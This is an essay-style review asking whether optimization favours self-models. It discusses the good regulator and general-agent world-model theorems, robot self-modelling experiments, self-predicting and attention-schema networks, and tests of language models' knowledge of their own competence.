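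The illusion is therefore weaker evidence of shared ancestry than it first appears. Humans and macaques could have inherited a rule such as "what is easy to see is easy to remember," or each could have learned it from experience. An error that follows from no useful rule would be better evidence of shared ancestry. Subias and colleagues recommend testing great apes and capuchins for the same illusion, which would help show how widespread it is among primates. Finding it in crows wouldn't settle its origin, because crows and primates might have inherited it from a still older ancestor. Finding it in a neural network trained from scratch, without human data about confidence, would show that it can arise without shared ancestry.

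## Does successful control require a self-model?

Counting how often self-recognition evolved doesn't explain why optimization would produce self-models at all. There may be a general reason that applies to animals, robots and networks alike. The argument has three premises:

1. Optimization for success in varied situations favors systems that predict the consequences of their actions.
2. Those consequences depend partly on the system's own body, abilities and state.
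3. A system can't predict them without representing these things about itself.

If all three are true, optimization favors self-models. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) gives a shorter version of this argument: an agent is part of the world it acts in, so a general enough model of that world must also cover the agent's own state, memory, uncertainty and possible actions.

The second premise is hard to dispute, since whether a branch holds depends on the animal that steps on it. The other two are less obvious. Several theorems are relevant to the first, but the third has much less support.

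### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady against disturbances, as a thermostat does. Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that regulators need models in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently.

In their setup, an event in the system, S, and the regulator's response, R, together determine an outcome, Z. The best regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which means that they vary as little as possible. Suppose the weather would leave an unheated room at 0, 5 or 10 degrees, equally often. A heater that adds 20, 15 or 10 degrees respectively keeps the room at 20, so the entropy is zero. If the heater chose randomly between adding 20 and 15 on the coldest days, the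 room would be at 15 degrees one time in six, and the entropy would rise to 0.65 bits.

The proof generalizes this example. If a regulator varies its response to an event, and the different responses lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by favoring one of them. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes, and the simplest optimal regulator gives only one response to each event. Its response is a function of the system's state, which is all Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

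Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem shows much less than the title of their paper suggests. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that just copied its input would count as a model. The proof also assumes that the regulator perceives the system's state perfectly, so it never has to infer that state. Even a regulator that responded the same way to every state could count, so a heater stuck on one setting in a perfectly insulated room would be a "model" of the weather. The theorem also measures success by low entropy, so a thermostat that always kept the room at −10 degrees would do as well as one that always kept it at a comfortable temperature. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators aren't models, but they call these unnecessarily complex.

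People still cite the theorem at face value. For example, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues against machine consciousness but accepts that regulation requires internal models. It denies only that such models are enough for experience.

Wentworth's repaired version is more useful. The regulator receives information in two rounds and must store a summary of the first before learning in the second which decision it faces. Suppose that it decides optimally, that it stores no more information than it needs, and that any difference in what it should believe about the system would change the best choice in at least one possible decision. Then its summary must correspond exactly to the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the system's states after the first round. Such a summary is close to what people usually mean by a model, although no real brain or network is optimal.

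Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses more. The observer starts with a set of good combinations of agent state and environment state, chosen so that the agent and environment never leave the set once they are in it. The observer then interprets an agent in a given state as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state. The theorem is very general, but the beliefs may be trivial. They range from a doorstop's single belief, which never changes, to the beliefs of a detective, which change with every clue.

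The theorem also covers agents that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady, but the model is still a model of the environment. Whether this counts against the argument for self-models depends on where the observer draws the boundary between agent and environment. Conant and Ashby describe a cow that generates heat when cold air reaches its skin, before its blood has cooled. If the agent is the whole cow, its environment is the weather. If the agent is only the part of the brain that controls temperature, its environment includes the rest of the cow, so a model of that environment is partly a model of the cow's body. Either way, these theorems concern what lies outside the controller, so they give no reason to expect the controller to model itself, for example by tracking how reliable its own memory is.

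### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. In that paper, a "world model" is an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Other people use the term more broadly, including for video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes.

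Their environment has a finite number of states, the agent always sees which one it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. The agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences. On every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can see which actions it chooses for different goals can then produce an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

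|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70 percent of the time. An experimenter tells the agent to press it ten times and lets it choose whether to aim for at most r openings or more than r. When r is 6, a perfect agent aims for more than 6, which has a 65 percent chance. When r is 7, it switches to at most 7, which has a 62 percent chance. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the probability of opening the door is between about 0.65 and 0.74.

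Longer goals give more precise estimates. For this button and an agent with δ = 0.1, the formula bounds the error at 0.10 when n is 51 and at 0.01 when n is 5,001. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

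*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. The extended theorem also holds for agents that can reach far fewer goals than the original requires.

These results support the first premise, but only for goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal lies one step ahead, an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. They also acknowledge that their main theorem shows the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A table listing the right move for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense.

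Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could replace explanations of advanced cognition that depend on social life or uncertain food supplies, since even simple navigation goals require a world model. The theorem could replace such explanations of self-models only if the agent's world model includes the agent.

### Whether the agent is in its own world model

In the theorem, the agent is outside the world, observing its states and choosing actions. The agent's body matters only through those states and the probabilities of moving between them. If the state includes the charge in a robot's battery, an accurate world model will cover how the robot's actions drain the battery and what the robot can no longer do when the charge is low.

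A body that never changes is less evident in an agent's world model than one that does. Suppose a robot clears a 2-meter gap 90 percent of the time. That success rate depends on both the gap and the robot's legs, and it would be higher for a robot with stronger legs. The world model therefore contains information about the robot, but no part of the model has to be about the robot alone.

If the robot gets tired and the state doesn't include tiredness, the same jump will succeed more often at some times than at others, and the original theorem no longer applies. Adding tiredness to the state solves this, and a capable agent must then have information about how tiredness affects its jumps. But in the theorem, tiredness is a variable like any other, so an agent could satisfy it while representing its own tiredness the same way it represents the wind.

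The theorem's world model also predicts what will follow each action, but not which action the agent will take. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that predict both, and calls the part that predicts their own actions the self-model. Other agents in their world form beliefs about them, so they have to consider their own behavior to predict what the others will do. This is a good reason to think that social life favors models of one's own behavior. But these agents are designed to have a self-model, so they are not evidence that optimization would produce one.

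An agent may also need to predict what it will know. An ape that plans ahead has to anticipate that looking into a tube will reveal where the food is in order to compare looking with choosing a tube immediately. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* generalizes this requirement to any agent that evaluates its future actions. Such an agent must represent its own future information. An ape that doesn't plan could still do well by following a simple rule, such as looking unless one tube already stands out.

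### Imagined actions

Planning may also require a self-model, because an animal that imagines actions has to avoid confusing them with real ones. *From foraging to autonoetic consciousness* (Hills and Butterfill, 2015) develops this argument from research on rats. Rats often pause where a maze divides. During these pauses, cells in the hippocampus, a brain region that represents places, fire in sequence as though the rat were running down one path and then the other.

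A 1949 experiment suggests what such activity might be for. A rat explored a T-shaped maze with food at both ends, in a light box at one and a dark box at the other. It then received electric shocks in a separate dark chamber. Back in the maze, it went to the light box, although nothing bad had happened to it in the dark one. It may have looked ahead in memory to the dark box and been reminded of the shocks.

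The simplest theory of how rats do this is that they run the brain processes they use for real actions but stop the muscles from moving. Hills and Butterfill call this the naive inhibition model and argue that it would be disastrous. A rat that imagined eating all the strawberries on the left would come to believe that the strawberries were gone. They propose a model with three steps instead:

1. The animal separates off something like a copy of its current state.
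2. It imagines a trip, and the imagined experiences affect only the copy.
3. When the trip ends, it keeps some of the results, such as where food is available, and discards others, such as having eaten it.

Hills and Butterfill call each imagined traveler a q-self, because it queries memory. They call the actual animal, as distinguished from these travelers, the p-self, or primal self. The primal self needs to last only as long as the planning, and the animal doesn't have to recognize it as the same self the next time it plans. Hills and Butterfill think a robot could have a primal self. In a university press release, *Self-awareness not unique to mankind* (2015), Hills goes further and concludes that humans can't be the only animals capable of self-awareness. The paper itself argues for a precursor of self-awareness, which is a safer conclusion.

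The argument may not support even that. A chess program tries out moves on a copy of the board and keeps them separate from moves in the actual game, but the board is not a representation of the program. Keeping imagined events apart from real ones therefore doesn't require a self-model. A rat, however, must protect representations of its own location and hunger. It updates these as it moves and eats, and uses them to choose a path, so they amount to a simple self-model. But a rat would need to track its location and hunger even if it never imagined anything, so imagination gives it a reason to protect this self-model from false updates, not a reason to have one.

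Hills and Butterfill also cite patients with damage to the hippocampus, who have difficulty imagining the future and a weaker sense of self. This fits their theory, although the damage could cause both problems independently.

Their theory doesn't predict that the primal self evolved many times. They argue that searching through memory grew out of searching for food, partly because dopamine is involved in both across vertebrates. They also argue that vertebrates inherited this way of foraging from a common ancestor. Rats and people may therefore have inherited the primal self from that ancestor too.

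### An agent that jumps gaps

A simple imaginary agent shows when the premises hold. It has to get past gaps between 1 and 4 meters wide, with every width equally common. It earns one point for jumping across a gap, loses four for falling in, and gets none for walking around it.

If an agent can always jump 3 meters, it should jump every gap narrower than that and walk around the rest. Optimization can build the number 3 into a rule, just as an engineer can build the length of a robot's forearm into its controller. The rule depends on a fact about the agent's body, but nothing updates the rule, so it is not a self-model. The third premise is therefore false for features of the agent that never change.

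Now suppose the agent is tired half the time and can't jump as far when it's tired. It can follow a fixed rule that ignores tiredness, or track how far it can currently jump and attempt only the gaps it can clear.

| Reach when rested and tired (meters) | Best fixed rule | Points per gap, fixed rule | Points per gap, tracking reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 and 3.00 | Jump gaps under 3.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
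| 3.05 and 2.95 | Jump gaps under 2.95 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 3.50 and 2.50 | Jump gaps under 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4.00 and 2.00 | Jump gaps under 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The more the agent's reach varies, the more the agent gains by tracking it. If tracking lowered the score by 0.05 points per gap, optimization would favor it in the last two rows but not in the first two. This matches Watson's simulation, in which metacognition evolved only where its benefits exceeded its drawbacks. The gain also depends on the penalty for falling. If a fall lost the agent only half a point, an agent that didn't track its reach could reasonably attempt every gap it can clear when rested, and the gain from tracking in the third row would fall by half.

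*50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum* (2020) observes that growing and handling different objects change the body's dynamics so drastically that genes can't specify our internal models in advance, and we have to learn them. Researchers distinguish two kinds of internal model. A forward model predicts the result of a motor command, such as how far a push will carry the agent. An inverse model works out the command needed for a desired result, and *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) treats the term as another name for the controller.

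What the agent has to represent also depends on what it can sense. If it can feel how tired it is, it may respond to that feeling directly and remember nothing, but otherwise it has to judge its reach from its recent jumps and remember the result until the next gap. Wentworth's repaired theorem describes this latter situation, with the recent jumps as the first round of information and the next gap as the second. With the stakes above, jumping is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 80 percent, so the agent needs to remember only one number, the widest gap it is 80 percent sure of clearing. If the penalty for falling also varied from gap to gap, the agent would have to remember its chance of clearing gaps of every width.

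In either case, the agent stores an estimate of its own ability, revises it after each jump, and uses it to decide. This is a self-model, and the general argument works here. The argument depends on an ability that varies, that the agent can't sense directly, and that affects decisions the agent can't foresee.

Even so, an outside cue could sometimes replace the self-model. An agent that always gets tired in the afternoon could use the time of day. To test for this, an experimenter could make the agent carry a weight in the morning, let it make a few short practice jumps, and see whether it then avoids wide gaps.

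### Reflexes and tangled knowledge

Some behavior needs no representation. *Body schema or the body as its own best model* (2022) gives the example of a dead trout, which can swim upstream under certain conditions by using vortices in the water. The roboticist Rodney Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, and the paper applies this to the body. An agent that can check its body whenever necessary may not need a stored description of it.

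Correcting errors from feedback works better for walking than for jumping. A walker that starts to slip can adjust its next step, but a jumper that pushes off too weakly finds out too late to correct the jump. Prediction is most valuable when mistakes have serious consequences and feedback arrives after the agent has committed to an action.

A reflex could still protect the jumper, for example if sore muscles blocked any attempt at a wide gap. The soreness would track the jumper's condition and affect its behavior, so one could call it a very simple self-model. But a reflex that only blocks jumps wouldn't help the jumper decide how much to carry or when to rest. The more of an agent's decisions depend on fatigue, the more it gains from using one estimate of fatigue for all of them.

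A network may also use information about itself without keeping it separate from information about the task. For the jumper in the third row of the table, let f be 0 when it is rested and 1 when it is tired. Its reach is 3.5 − f meters, so it should jump a gap of g meters whenever g + f is less than 3.5. A single artificial neuron can add g and f and make the right decision every time. But the neuron's activity would be the same for a 3.2-meter gap when the jumper is rested as for a 2.2-meter gap when it is tired. The neuron represents whether a gap is jumpable, and no part of the calculation represents reach alone.

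The main weakness of the third premise is that predicting the consequences of one's actions requires information about oneself, but not a separate representation that other tasks can use. Training on many tasks that all depend on the agent's reach might favor a separate variable, because the network could then learn about its reach once and use that knowledge in every task. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training finds that solution. Comparisons of robots with and without a self-model, such as those in *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (2022), measure how much having one helps, but a benefit doesn't guarantee that training would produce a self-model.

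### Networks that represent the world alike

Networks do seem to converge in how they represent the outside world. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that separately trained networks represent it in increasingly similar ways. Networks' representations also resemble those in brains. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* (Dittrich and Kinne, 2025) reviews evidence that networks trained to recognize objects can predict much of how neurons respond in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing.

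Dittrich and Kinne attribute the resemblance between brains and networks to pressure to predict efficiently in changing conditions. A network that recognizes cows partly by the grass around them has to learn an exception for every cow on a beach, while one that relies on the animal's shape does not. They argue that limited resources and changing conditions favor the second kind of representation in both brains and machines. But brains and networks may also resemble each other because they process similar images and solve similar tasks, or because of how engineers design the networks. Dittrich and Kinne propose testing these explanations by keeping the data and architecture the same while varying how conditions change during training.

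A network that labels photographs has no body and takes no actions, so none of this is evidence about self-models. One could extend the argument to an agent that acts. "Any gap under 3 meters is safe" is a shortcut that fails when the agent gets tired, so training with varied fatigue and loads might favor a network that represents its own reach. However, Dittrich and Kinne make their main claims about systems that predict without acting.

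Convergent self-models would also look different from convergent models of the world. Two networks may represent a cat similarly because they see the same cat, but two robots with different legs should represent themselves differently. A search for matching representations could therefore miss self-models that arose independently in both robots. A better test would check whether each robot has an internal variable that tracks its own reach, and whether changing that variable changes which gaps it tries to jump.

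## Self-models in robots and small neural networks

Most experiments on self-models in robots and small neural networks can't show whether training tends to produce them, because engineers design the system to have one. They may write the self-model themselves, add a component that learns one, or reward the system for predicting itself. A self-model is evidence that optimization tends to produce them only if it appears because it helps with some other task.

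### The robot that lost part of a leg

Research on robot self-models largely goes back to the "starfish" robot, which learned to limp after losing part of a leg. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described it in 2006. It had eight motorized joints and two tilt sensors, and it started with no description of how its parts fitted together. It built one in four steps:

1. The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted.
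2. A program searched for 15 candidate bodies that would explain the readings.
3. The program found a movement for which the candidates predicted very different readings, and the robot performed it. Steps 2 and 3 then repeated.
4. After 16 movements, the program used the most accurate candidate to plan a way of walking.

The third step matters because a movement that tilts every candidate the same way can't show which one is right. In 30 runs of each method, the robot inferred its structure correctly more often when it chose movements this way than when it moved at random. After the damage, the same process shortened the broken leg in the model.

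The starfish robot meets all three conditions for a self-model, but its designers decided in advance that it would have one. They wrote the simulator in which the candidate bodies moved, the search that generated those bodies, and the rule for using the best one. The robot only had to find out what its body was like.

### Bodies with more joints

In *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, Robert Kwiatkowski, Lipson and two colleagues measured how much a self-model helps six simulated robots with different numbers of degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). Each robot moved at random while a network, the self-model, learned to predict the robot's next state from its current state and motor commands. A controller then learned to walk by practicing within these predictions. For comparison, another controller learned from the same amount of data without a self-model, using ordinary reinforcement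 learning (trial and error with a reward).

With 1,000 recorded steps, the self-model helped more in robots with more degrees of freedom. A straight line accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the benefit (R² = 0.90), but this strong relationship rests on six robots, which also differed in shape and balance. The team then tested a real four-legged robot with 12 motors and reported an improvement of 3,000 percent. That percentage is not very informative, because the robot never managed to walk without a self-model, and almost any success is a huge percentage improvement when the baseline is close to zero.

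A controller also learned to jump by training on the same self-model's predictions, without new data from the robot. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that simple organisms with few tasks can get by with one model that mixes body and task, while complex organisms learn faster if they separate the two. They think this advantage may have contributed to the origin of human self-awareness.

The experiment supports the first half of that argument better than the second. The researchers gave only one of the two learners a separate network for predicting the body, so they measured how much a self-model helps but didn't test whether one would appear. They also didn't check whether the other learner had developed a self-model inside its controller. The learned model included friction and gravity as well as the body, because it predicted how the robot would move on the ground where it had collected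 its data.

### Robots that find their own bodies

Newer robots start with less information about themselves. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes a self-model as something a robot can acquire at any time without human intervention, although people still decide that it will.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, trained a system to pick out a 29-joint humanoid robot in camera images that also showed a person or an identical robot. The images had no labels showing which body was the robot's own. Instead, the system learned to give images higher scores when they came from the same moment as a given set of the robot's joint angles. Those angles should match one of the bodies in an image from that moment, and probably none in an image from another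 time, so the system learned which posture goes with which joint angles.

The method chose the right body in 99.7 percent of images with a person and in 99.5 percent of simulated scenes with an identical robot, where appearance was no help. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two general-purpose models given the same scenes and joint angles, scored between 43 and 63 percent. The method resembles Mitchell's kinesthetic-visual matching, but it matches posture instead of movement. The results show that matching can be enough to pick out one's own body without any wider concept of self, at least when there are only two candidates.

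The researchers then used the robot's outlines in these images to train a three-dimensional self-model, which predicts the space the body will fill at any set of joint angles. The model's overlap with the true shape was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as with perfect labels. When the researchers swapped the two bodies in half of the training images, the overlap fell to 0.11. Using its self-model, the real robot reached a lamp in 44 of 50 attempts, and reached it through a hole in a board in 10 of 14.

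A self-model can reproduce a robot's appearance and still get its dimensions wrong. To avoid this, Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, fitted the position and direction of each joint's axis as explicit numbers. On a real six-joint arm, their model predicted the position of the arm's end with a median error of 6.4 millimeters, compared with 11.7 millimeters for a calibrated version of the standard model.

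Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blur and noise in camera images made robots worse at predicting their own shape, at planning and at recovering from damage. Cleaning up the images restored most of the performance. The method in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) uses a motion sensor instead of cameras. The damaged robot walks with its old gait, and a program compares the sensor's readings with simulations of possible damage.

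Robots can also recover from damage without a self-model, by adjusting their control directly through trial and error. According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), these methods often depend on the damaged robot still moving much as it did before, while self-modeling can handle larger changes but needs a lot of data.

### Rewarding a network for predicting itself

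A network without a body can still model its own internal activity. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to do a task and, at the same time, to predict the activations (the outputs of the neurons) in one or more of their own layers. The loss was

L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n) Σ (âᵢ − aᵢ)²

where L_c is the ordinary loss on the task, aᵢ is one of the n activations, and âᵢ is the network's prediction of it. The weights w_c and w_s set how much each part counts.

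The three tasks were recognizing handwritten digits, sorting small color photographs into ten categories, and judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers measured complexity in two ways. One was the spread of the last layer's connection weights, since weights close to zero contribute little. The other was the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses from how its loss changes when the parameters shift slightly from their trained values.

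Self-prediction lowered both measures on all three tasks, and giving it more weight usually lowered them further. It raised accuracy slightly on film reviews but not on digits or photographs. The smallest digit networks, with 64 or 128 neurons in the hidden layer, failed to learn the main task properly when self-prediction had a weight of 20 or 50. Their complexity scores were also unreliable, because training had not reached a stable solution.

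These networks predicted themselves because they were trained to, so they aren't evidence that self-modeling emerges on its own. They arguably had no self-models, because nothing in the network used the predictions, and the researchers removed those outputs before measuring complexity. Self-prediction affected how the network developed, but the trained network did its task without it.

### Whether the networks only became duller

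A network could lower this loss by making its activations small or constant, leaving little to predict. A reader raised this objection in the comments on *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, a post in which members of the team discuss the paper. If networks do this, the extra loss would indirectly penalize large activations.

A network can reduce its self-prediction error by shrinking its activations, even if its predictions are no more accurate relative to the size of those activations. If the last layer predicts the activations a as Wa + b, the prediction error is (W − I)a + b, where I is the identity matrix, which copies its input exactly. For a single neuron with W = 0.8 and b = 0, an activation of 5 gives a prediction of 4 and a squared error of 1. If the activation shrinks to 1, the squared error falls to 0.04, although the prediction is still off by 20 percent.

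The network could also reach zero error by copying its activations (W = I), which would hardly amount to self-knowledge. The team reports that W moved toward I but never reached it, and attributes this to training finding local optima. That explanation is incomplete, because if the activations stayed fixed, this part of the loss would have no poor local optima. But the pressure to copy exactly weakens as activations shrink, so W could stay short of I if the activations became small.

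One result counts against the explanation that the networks merely shrank their activations. A network with smaller activations needs larger weights in its last layer to give equally confident answers, but those weights became smaller. However, the networks might have become less confident without becoming less accurate. A control experiment could penalize the size of the activations directly and test whether complexity falls as much. The team agreed that this was a good idea but had not yet run it. It would also help to measure the share of the variation in their activations that the networks could predict, since shrinking all the activations would not improve that figure.

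### Attention schemas and cooperation

An attention schema, a simplified model of one's own attention, gives a network something more useful to predict. In a network, attention lets some parts of the input influence the output more than others. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), Liu, Bolotta and colleagues compared five ways of combining attention with a component that might control it. Their agents played two cooperative games, avoiding ghosts and cleaning a maze. The best-performing design had a component that learned to predict attention and could switch parts of it off, but the researchers called the results preliminary and the advantage marginal.

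Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether an attention schema helps networks interpret each other. The researchers recorded the attention of one network, the sender, as it classified pictures, and then scrambled half of the records. A second network, the receiver, learned to tell the real records from the scrambled ones, a task on which guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

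| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema made a network somewhat better at judging others and much easier for others to judge. In a second task, pairs of networks colored a picture together and lost reward when they chose the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks had schemas earned an average reward of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without schemas 1.76. The schema didn't improve ordinary picture classification or the learning of a new classification task, so the extra components didn't make the networks better at everything.

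These results suggest another way social life could favor self-models. An animal that models itself might become more predictable to its partners, which helps when they hunt together. But being predictable is a disadvantage against rivals or predators, so the benefit would depend on how much of the animal's social life is cooperative.

However, the networks with schemas also had a mechanism for switching off parts of their attention, which the others lacked. Attention with many zeros may be easier to tell from a scrambled version, whether or not the network predicts its own attention. Testing a network with the switches but no reward for self-prediction would separate the two explanations. In any case, the researchers built the schema in and trained it with its own loss.

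### Networks that learn from their own damage

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) describes a system that disables parts of a network, records how much the output changes, and learns to predict the effects of damage it hasn't tried. Tomaszewski calls this self-interventional learning. The main tests used an artificial network with 24 components, whose roles he set in advance and hid from the learner.

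Some components were redundant, like two pumps that can each drain a basement alone. Disabling either one does little, but disabling both is a disaster. If c(i) is the effect of disabling component i, the interaction between two components is

J = c(i and j) − c(i) − c(j)

For example, if disabling either component alone has an effect of 0.01 and disabling both has an effect of 0.30, J is 0.28. A learner that only adds the separate effects would predict 0.02 and miss the danger of disabling both.

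After trying each of the 24 components alone and four pairs, the system predicted the effects of untried pairs with an average error of 0.034, which fell to 0.015 after 56 pairs. As a control, Tomaszewski shuffled the results among the pairs, so that the system learned from the same numbers attached to the wrong damage. In that experiment, the error was 0.074 with the shuffled results and 0.014 with the correctly matched ones.

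The system then had to choose which of six pairs of components it could disable with the least harm. Its regret, on a scale where 0 is the best choice and 1 the worst, was 0.26 when it used its predictions and 0.38 when it chose at random. Adding the separate effects of disabling each component gave 0.29, which was not significantly worse than using the predictions. Compared with this addition method, the self-model did far better when the choice depended on redundant components (0.01 against 0.33) and far worse on ordinary pairs (0.21 against 0.01). It also failed to learn which components worked only in combination. In image networks, choosing repairs with a self-model beat testing them directly by about half a percentage point on pictures of clothing, but made almost no difference on the color photographs that Premakumar and colleagues also used.

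The title overstates what the network does. A separate program chooses the damage, and a separate statistical model learns from the results. The network and these programs together have a self-model, but Tomaszewski designed it. His results also show that a working self-model may be no better than a simple rule.

### Self-models that appeared without a reward

The best evidence of emergence comes from an agent that had to catch a falling ball. In an earlier version of the task, Wilterson and Graziano found that the agent needed an attention schema, but they had wired the schema to copy the agent's attention. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) removed that wiring to see whether the agent would learn to track its attention anyway.

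The ball was one black pixel on a grid, and random black pixels appeared everywhere except inside a small attention window that the agent could move. The agent earned rewards for keeping the ball inside the window and for catching it with a paddle. It could also see and move a black square on a second grid, but it earned no reward for moving the square in any particular way.

| Version of the agent | Tracking reward (maximum 4) | Catching reward (maximum 2) |
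|---|---|---|
| Free to move the square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Same agent, square moves at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Same agent, square removed | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| Square wired to copy attention | 3.73 | 1.77 |

The agent relied on the square. A separate network could locate the attention window exactly 61 percent of the time from the square alone, compared with 40 percent when the square moved at random. It succeeded 60 percent of the time from what the agent saw on the main grid, and 81 percent from both together. Although the square didn't copy the window's movements, it gave the agent enough information to do as well as with a wired schema.

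The square helped most at intermediate levels of noise. With no noise, the ball is the only black pixel and is easy to find. With maximum noise, everything outside the window is black, so the window is easy to see. In between, the agent can't readily tell where it is attending. This fits the theoretical argument that a self-model is most useful when a system can't sense its own state directly.

The researchers built part of this result into the setup. The square was the same size as the attention window, started in the same place and moved down the grid with it, and the agent had no other memory. They also trained only one agent at each noise level. Because a successful agent keeps the ball inside its window, a square that tracked the ball would also indicate where the window was. Pushing the window away from the ball could show which of the two the square follows.

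*Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026) looks for a self-model in a controller with no component dedicated to one. A simulated robot learned several behaviors over 50 training cycles. The researchers grouped neurons that were active together and called the largest group in each layer the "self." Across 10 training runs, this group changed less than the other neurons when the robot learned new behaviors. The difference was weaker in a control robot that learned only to walk.

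A group of neurons that stays stable while the robot's tasks change may represent its body, which also stays the same, but stability alone doesn't show that the neurons represent anything about the robot. Gravity and the floor stay the same too, and the neurons could be stable because every behavior needs the same basic rhythm. A stronger test would lengthen the robot's legs in one experiment and change gravity in another, while keeping the behaviors the same. Neurons that represent the body should respond differently to the two changes, and altering their activity should make the robot move as though its legs were a different length.

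## What language models know about themselves

A language model can describe itself in far more detail than any robot can, but its descriptions are harder to trust. It learned from text in which people constantly describe themselves, and Lindsey notes that this text shows a model how to act introspective whether or not it is. Experimenters therefore look for self-knowledge that a model could not have learned from this text. They have tested whether models can tell which questions they will answer correctly, how they will behave, and what is happening in their own activations.

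### Which questions a model can answer

Research on models' knowledge of their own competence dates to at least 2022, when Saurav Kadavath and colleagues studied calibration in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. As with the image classifier, well-calibrated probabilities count as a self-model only if the model uses them.

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested whether language models use knowledge about themselves, with two games modeled on animal experiments, including opt-out tests. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. The prompt shows how the teammate did on earlier questions. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he could check whether it passed the teammate the ones it had got wrong.

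A model could do this just by noticing that a question looks difficult. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after removing the influence of others, here features such as the question's topic and length. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest correlation between a model's earlier correctness and its decision to answer was 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Correctness is a crude measure because a model can be confidently wrong. When Ackerman instead used the spread of the model's probabilities over the answer options, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5.

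Newer models generally did better, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to outscore both of its members, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of science questions and 8.6 on one set of factual questions. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too often instead of delegating, and some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Like capuchins, they may monitor their uncertainty better than we can tell from their choices. Models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they did better than average on them. A model that had learned from text that people find numbers hard to remember would make this kind of mistake.

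The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman showed each model a question it had answered before, told it that its answer had been wrong without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have said. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so a control prompt said only that the earlier answer had been lost. A model that changed 30 percent of its answers under the control prompt and 65 percent when told they were wrong would achieve half of the possible increase (35 of 70 points), which is roughly the best that any model did. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, changed their answers in ways that random guessing, picking implausible options or adding noise could not explain.

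Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, found a sharper limit in 28 models, using a text game that tests whether a model can treat itself as one more character with a limited view. Characters, including the model's own, enter and leave a room while objects move between containers. Before naming what is in a container, the model can give up half a point to ask its teammate. It should ask only if it left the room while others stayed behind. When the models had to choose immediately, none did notably better than chance, even those that tracked other characters' knowledge as well as people did. When they could reason in writing first, several recent models did as well as people. The game requires no privileged access, because the text reveals everything the model's character has seen.

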